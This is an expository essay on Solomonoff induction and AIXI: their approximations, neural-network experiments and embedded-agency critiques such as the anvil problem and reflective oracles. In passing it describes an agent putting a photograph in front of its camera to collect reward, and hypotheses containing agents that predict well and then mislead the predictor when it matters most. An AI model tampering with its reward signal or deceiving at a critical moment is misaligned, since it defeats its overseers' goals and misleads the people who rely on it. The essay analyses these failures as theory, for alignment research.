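Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability could serve as a "gold standard" for induction systems even though no program can compute it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend this idea with a comparison to chess. Searching every possible continuation to the end of the game would give perfect play, but no computer could finish the search. Programs that search a small part of the possible continuations still play very well, and in 1997 one of them beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

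The comparison with chess is imperfect because we can check a chess program's approximations against exact answers in simple endgames, but we have no such check for the universal prior. AIXI is even harder to approximate. Leike proved that no procedure can settle on AIXI's exact choices in the limit, because the procedure can't always determine whether two actions are exactly tied. This problem disappears if we accept actions within a small margin of the best.

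One working approximation uses context tree weighting, a method from data compression. It averages over all tree-shaped models that predict the next bit from at most the last $d$ bits, giving simpler models more weight. There are 458,330 such models for $d=5$, and the number roughly squares each time $d$ increases by one, but a single data structure gives the exact average over all of them. The agent MC-AIXI-CTW combines this predictor with a search that samples possible futures. Without knowing the rules, the same agent learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man. Its guarantees cover only sources that such short-memory models can describe, which excludes the digits of π, for example.

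*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces a newer proposal, AIQI, which applies induction directly to the total reward over the next $H$ steps and does not need a full model of the environment. *From AGI to ASI* presents brute-force versions of AIXI as less promising, because even a steady improvement in their intelligence scores would require very rapidly growing amounts of computation.

### Experiments with neural networks

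In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train neural networks to approximate Solomonoff's universal predictor. They ran random programs on universal machines and trained the networks to predict the output. The networks included transformers, the type used in today's language models. On data from a universal prior, the prior's own forecasts have the lowest possible average log loss. A network that keeps reducing its loss on such data therefore moves towards the universal prior, or in practice towards a version with limited running time. Grau-Moya and colleagues concluded that networks could learn general prediction strategies this way.

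*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies how well the guarantees hold when training is imperfect. Let $\eta$ be the relative entropy between the training mixture and the network's forecasts, so that a perfect network has $\eta=0$. Suppose we test the network on sources weighted by a different reference machine, and that complexities on the two machines differ by at most $b$ bits. The average total error then exceeds the ideal by at most a constant times $b+4^b\eta$. This bound has the same form for any two machines, but $4^b$ is already about a million when $b=10$, so $\eta$ would have to be below about a millionth to keep the second term small. Fine-tuning on one kind of task improves the guarantee for that task but weakens it for the original mixture.

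Putnam's argument also applies to any trained network, because the network is a computable predictor, so some computable sequence defeats it at every step. If the training mixture gives that sequence weight $w$, then $\eta$ must eventually grow in proportion to $w$ times the length of the data. This may not matter in practice, since $w$ is around $2^{-1000}$ for a sequence whose shortest program has 1,000 bits. But with a weight that small, the network could predict a single complex source very badly with almost no effect on $\eta$, so an average like $\eta$ is weak evidence of how well the network predicts any one such source.

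Mingard and colleagues tested whether neural networks are biased toward simple functions before training. According to Sterkenburg, they studied networks that compute Boolean functions, which turn a string of bits into a single bit. They set the network's parameters at random many times and estimated the probability of each function. This probability fell roughly as $2^{-\tilde K}$, where $\tilde K$ estimates the function's complexity by how short Lempel-Ziv, a standard compression algorithm, can make its table of outputs. Different ways of drawing the parameters gave similar results.

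There are $2^{128}$ Boolean functions of seven bits, so a uniform draw would give each a probability of $2^{-128}$. With a probability of $2^{-\tilde K}$, a function with a complexity of 20 bits would be $2^{108}$ times as likely. Mingard and colleagues suggest that this bias towards simple functions helps to explain why networks generalise well, if real data are simple in the same way. They also see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction, since both include all hypotheses in principle and give much more weight to simple ones.

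*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) claims that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. It notes that a language model, together with the pseudo-random numbers that select its words, works as a deterministic Turing machine. That is true, but also true of every other program that makes predictions, including very bad ones.

### What an approximation keeps

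Sterkenburg generalizes this objection. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal machine and limit on computation. We therefore learn nothing about a system's quality from calling it an approximation. Putnam's argument already rules out the universal guarantee. Sterkenburg thinks the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, and that designers would do better to ask which assumptions suit their data. On this view, the finding about Boolean functions identifies one particular bias, and we still have to explain why that bias suits real data.

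Neth's dilemma is that the two standard defences of Solomonoff's method conflict. Critics object that the predictor can't be computed and that the choice of reference machine is arbitrary. Supporters answer that we can use approximations and that the forecasts from different machines converge in the end. But the forecasts of different approximations need not converge, so relying on approximations undermines the convergence defence.

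The dilemma seems a sound objection to universal claims. Sterkenburg's point that anything can count as an approximation is a weaker objection to experiments that fix the machine in advance, as Grau-Moya and colleagues did, because a network can then clearly match a particular target more or less closely. Such an experiment can't show that the target suits the data we care about, so we still have to test the network on those data, as we would with any other learning method.

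## The objection that the predictor stands outside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that AIXI is a poor model of a real agent because it resembles someone playing a video game. The player sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. Nothing in the game can damage the player's brain, and the player doesn't need to think about how that brain works. A real agent, however, runs on hardware inside the world it is trying to predict, and events in that world can overheat, copy or smash the hardware.

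Demski and Garrabrant wrote this at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had made the same objection to Solomonoff's predictor in a series of posts from 2013 and 2014. *Naturalized Induction* (Bensinger, 2020) collects the posts and names the missing theory. Naturalized induction is the problem of designing a reasoner that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world. Embedded agency is the wider study of agents that are parts of the world they act in.

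None of these writers disputes the 1978 proof. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, cites it and accepts that the predictor can learn any computable environment. Their main objection is also not that the predictor is impossible to run. Demski and Garrabrant would welcome a theory with that limitation, as long as it described the problem real agents face. Their critique combines several objections, which affect the theorem in different ways.

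### The predictor is missing from its own hypotheses

The hypotheses in the universal prior are programs, and no program can compute the predictor. So none of these hypotheses fully describes a world that contains the predictor.

When a predictor's forecasts affect what it is predicting, the theorem's premise that the source is computable can fail. Suppose a lamp comes on whenever the predictor gives light a probability of one half or less, and otherwise stays dark. As in Putnam's argument, the total squared error then grows without limit. Demski and Garrabrant compare such cases to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and deliberately build something else.

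However, the theorem's premise concerns only the data, which some program must be able to generate. A predictor that watches the weather from a sealed room may receive such data even though no program could simulate the predictor itself. The premise fails only when the predictor's own workings affect the data in a way that no program can reproduce.

Demski and Garrabrant also point out that the log-loss guarantee doesn't require a computable world. With the lamp, the predictor loses at least one bit per step, so the guarantee implies that any computable rival loses at least $n-k$ bits over $n$ steps, where $2^{-k}$ is the rival's dominance constant. Always forecasting one half loses exactly $n$ bits, so no computable rival improves on that by more than $k$ bits. But if no hypothesis is true, the weights on the hypotheses may oscillate forever, and estimates of hidden quantities may be badly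 wrong. The known optimality results for AIXI's actions also require a true hypothesis.

Limiting the predictor's computing power doesn't remove the problem. A predictor that runs a million programs for 1,000 steps each before every forecast uses about a billion steps. A program that simulated the predictor's whole world, including the predictor, would therefore exceed the 1,000-step limit. Soares concludes that such a predictor would assign zero probability to its own existence.

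### No account of where the data come from

Solomonoff's hypotheses are programs that print the data. One of them might do this by simulating a physical universe, finding a camera in it and printing the camera's signal. Such a program contains a rule that connects physical events with data, without the rule being stated separately. Bensinger wanted this rule to be an explicit hypothesis of its own, which he called a bridge hypothesis.

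The objection doesn't contradict any of the theorem's premises, because the theorem requires only that the data come from a computable distribution. If it takes 500 bits to describe the physics and another 300 to locate the camera that records the data, then the distribution's description length $k$ is about 800 bits, and the total expected squared error is at most about 277.

Problems arise when we want to use the hypotheses for more than predicting the data. Soares imagines an agent whose goal is to make diamond, defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. To pursue this goal, the agent has to find the atoms inside a program that may not represent them in any recognisable way. Two programs could also print the same data forever but model different amounts of diamond outside the camera's view.

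We could avoid defining diamond by rewarding the agent for what it sees, but then it would have an incentive to control what it sees. An agent rewarded for smiling faces on its video feed could put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera.

Soares also asks how to score a reasoner when its environment can change the reasoner's internal parts. Solomonoff never had to answer this, because his predictor receives only the next bit from its environment.

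### The anvil

Suppose a robot controlled by AIXI considers dropping an anvil on its own computer. It can learn from observation what anvils do to other objects, including other computers. But its hypotheses only specify which observations and rewards follow its actions, and its observations have never stopped before. It has no special reason to expect this anvil to stop them.

In an imagined dialogue in *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014), one speaker proposes lowering the robot's reward as it lifts the anvil, so that it learns to avoid danger without having to understand death. This could work for dangers that its trainers foresee. A commenter on the post suggested running the agent on several machines in different places. It could then discover that it gets no more data from a place once the machine there is destroyed. From this, it seems the agent could reasonably expect that losing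 every machine would end all its data, though it could never check.

The 1978 theorem assumes that the data never end, so it does not apply to a source that might stop. Solomonoff's normalised prior $P$ also rules out an end to the data by construction. The unnormalised prior $M$ assigns some probability to there being no next symbol. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets this probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying.

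"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that an agent whose predictor allows for the data to end treats that ending, its death, exactly like a reward of zero forever. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore change what the agent does. If staying alive pays 0.5 per step, the agent avoids certain death. If we subtract 1 from every reward, staying alive pays −0.5 and the agent prefers to die. If the data could never end, the subtraction would not change its choices.

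Survival also makes the agent overconfident. Suppose it gives equal weight to a safe world and to one that kills it with probability 10% at each step. If it survives 20 steps, the weight of the dangerous world falls to 11%, even if that is the world it lives in. Only its own death could correct the mistake. Martin and colleagues use Solomonoff's bound to prove more generally that, on the path AIXI actually follows, its estimate of the risk of death goes to zero, whatever the true risk.

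This doesn't make the agent believe that every action is safe, because if it never steps off a cliff, it gets no evidence that it would survive the fall. So the death interpretation lets AIXI represent what the anvil might do, but the probability it assigns to that outcome still depends heavily on the prior.

Soares's "Heating Up game" illustrates a problem besides damage. An agent can take one prize from a box, or crack a code and take all ten. Cracking the code takes so much computation that the agent may overheat, and the box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat. The result depends on how the agent thinks as well as on what it does, but AIXI's environments receive only its actions. In the comments on the forum post announcing *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (2015), a reader suggested giving the agent heat sensors. These would measure the agent's temperature,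 but the environment program would still have no direct record of the computation that produced the heat.

### Unlimited reasoning

Once Solomonoff's predictor has identified the program behind its data, it can predict everything the program will print. After seeing enough binary digits of π, it assigns probability close to 1 to the correct digit at position $10^{100}$. A person can know the definition of π and still assign equal probability to 0 and 1 at that position. That person has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows.

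This objection does not contradict the theorem's premises, since the theorem is about a predictor with unlimited computing power. But it does limit what we can learn from the theorem about real reasoners. To update the weight of a hypothesis, we need to know what probability it assigned to the data, and calculating that may take more computing power than we have.

Putting a computable prior on mathematical statements doesn't solve this on its own. Demski and Garrabrant explain that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. The prior therefore contains no correct hypothesis, and its probabilities can change drastically as new proofs arrive. Logical induction, introduced by Garrabrant and colleagues in 2016, instead assigns probabilities that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit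 without limit.

### Hypotheses that contain agents

A bounded number of errors can still be harmful if something chooses when they happen. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a search over a rich enough set of possibilities may turn up agents with goals of their own. Some programs in the universal prior simulate whole worlds, and the inhabitants of those worlds might realise that their output affects somebody's forecasts. They could predict accurately for years and then mislead the predictor when it mattered most. For a fixed sequence with $k=100$, the log-loss guarantee allows the predictor to give 90% to the wrong bit 30 times, and one such error might be enough to cause harm. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* mentions a severe penalty on computation as one possible defence. It is unclear whether such programs would have enough weight to affect the predictions.

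### Treating actions as data

The most direct fix is to have the universal prior predict the agent's actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the resulting agent joint AIXI in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They note that researchers had usually assumed this agent would fail but hadn't proved it.

Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that copies each action. The actions 0, 1, 1 produce the history 00 11 11, so every second bit repeats the one before it. They show that for some sequences of actions, the unnormalised prior's probability for the copied bit doesn't converge to 1. Such a sequence must be incomputable, so the history as a whole has no computable source, and dominance doesn't guarantee convergence. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem, because it takes the actions as given and includes the copying environment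 among its hypotheses.

Solomonoff's normalisation fixes this example and makes the forecasts converge to the right answer in every deterministic computable environment that keeps producing data, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to random environments, but the question is open. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that cause the failure, so their proof doesn't show that the agent behaves badly. Joint AIXI treats its actions as part of the world's data, but it is still too powerful to appear among its own hypotheses.

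### Reflective oracles

Solomonoff saw in 1964 that his average over all computable hypotheses could not itself be one of those hypotheses. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this problem by giving programs access to a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle.

A program can query the oracle about whether some machine, on a given input, prints 1 with probability greater than $p$. That machine may query the same oracle. If the machine always prints something, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is above $p$ and no when it is below, and it may randomise when the probability is exactly $p$. The oracle also has some freedom in how it answers when the machine might never print anything.

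A machine can ask the oracle whether it is more likely to print 1 than 0, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $q$, the machine prints 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ is below one half, $1-q$ is above it, so the oracle should always answer yes, which contradicts $q$ being below one half. A $q$ above one half fails in the same way. The oracle is therefore consistent only if it answers by a fair coin toss, which makes the machine print 1 exactly half the time.

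*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) applies the oracle to a problem from game theory. Players who learn by Bayes's rule will learn to predict each other if each gives some prior probability to the other's actual strategy. This condition, called a grain of truth, is hard to meet because the best reply to a set of strategies is often more complex than any strategy in the set.

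The prisoner's dilemma is an example. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In a repeated game, suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some fixed step, or until the other player defects, and always defect after that. The best reply is another strategy of this kind. If the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best reply may no longer be in the set.

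Leike and colleagues start with all probabilistic programs that can consult the oracle and weight them much as Solomonoff did. The oracle also assigns the probability lost when a program stops producing output, so each hypothesis becomes a proper measure. A program with the oracle can then compute the weighted average, so the average is itself one of the hypotheses.

The best policy is also in the class. Suppose action A has an expected value of 0.7 and action B has one of 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. A program can print 1 with probability $(0.7-0.4+1)/2=0.65$, and the agent queries the oracle on whether this probability is above one half. The oracle must return yes, so the agent picks A. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, since either action is equally good. This avoids the problem of exact ties, which make AIXI's choices so hard to approximate.

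An agent of this kind can give positive weight to a world that contains other agents as powerful as itself. Dominance holds again, so the 1978 argument applies to these worlds too. If the lamp uses the oracle to do the opposite of what is forecast, it eventually behaves like a fair coin, and the predictor learns to forecast a probability of one half.

Leike and colleagues also proved that a program can approximate one such oracle. The program answers the first $k$ questions to limited precision and tests the answers by running the machines for $k$ steps. It then moves on to $k+1$ questions and backtracks if it finds no consistent way to continue. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the answers eventually settle, although we can't know when.

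*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, August 2025) reports that the earlier paper had not quite stated or proved a solution to the original problem. It gives one for Bayesian players who know the repeated game they are playing. Players who don't know the game can still get stuck because of dogmatic priors. If they use Thompson sampling instead, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. A program can approximate these strategies in the limit.

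Reflective oracles allow a predictor to include itself in its own hypotheses, at least in worlds that work with the same oracle. The approach doesn't cover how sensors produce data or how an anvil affects the agent's hardware. Wyeth and Hutter consider it excellent, but call its unlimited computation a serious limitation and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

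### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, from November 2025, combines reflective oracles with prediction of the agent's own actions. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent. When the agent considers an action, it estimates what else is likely to be true in universes where it takes that action.

This changes the prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A standard agent treats the other's choice as independent of its own. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability $q$, it expects $3q$ from cooperating and $1+3q$ from defecting, so it always defects.

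A self-predicting agent can treat its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice. If it is certain that both will choose alike, it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. If the chance that they choose alike is $s$, it expects $3s$ from cooperating and $4-3s$ from defecting, so it cooperates when $s$ is above two thirds.

This way of choosing is called evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action causes, so it should defect, because neither copy's choice causes the other's. Agents following the two theories can agree on every forecast and still choose different actions, so the 1978 theorem can't settle which theory is right.

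The universal prior gives self-predicting agents a reason to expect other agents to be similar to them. Describing two unrelated agents of 500 bits each takes about 1,000 bits. If the second agent is a copy and an instruction to repeat the first takes 20 bits, the total is 520. The universe with copies therefore starts with about $2^{480}$ times the weight of the universe with unrelated agents, if the rest of the two descriptions is the same. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that a universal prior always creates some dependence between an agent's policy and its environment. But the paper guarantees only that the agents eventually choose almost optimally by their own beliefs, and those beliefs could exaggerate how similar the agents are.

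Demski and Garrabrant illustrate another problem with self-prediction using a choice between \$5 and \$10. An agent that is certain it will take the \$5 assigns zero probability to taking the \$10, so calculating what would follow from taking the \$10 means dividing zero by zero. A universal prior avoids this because it never gives an action exactly zero probability. But when the agent almost never takes an action, its forecast of the outcome may depend on hypotheses that the data have barely tested.

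The framework still assumes unlimited reasoning, but it could partly answer the objection about damage. It allows hypotheses which predict that a blow to the agent's computer will change its later actions, whereas ordinary AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can alter its policy. The agent would still need some evidence or a suitable prior before it gave that possibility much weight.

It also doesn't tell the agent which physical object is doing its calculations. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had gone further in 2012 with a model in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter think this may capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is another approach to naturalized induction. Its hypotheses concern the physical world and the computations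 that take place in it, as Vanessa Kosoy explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).
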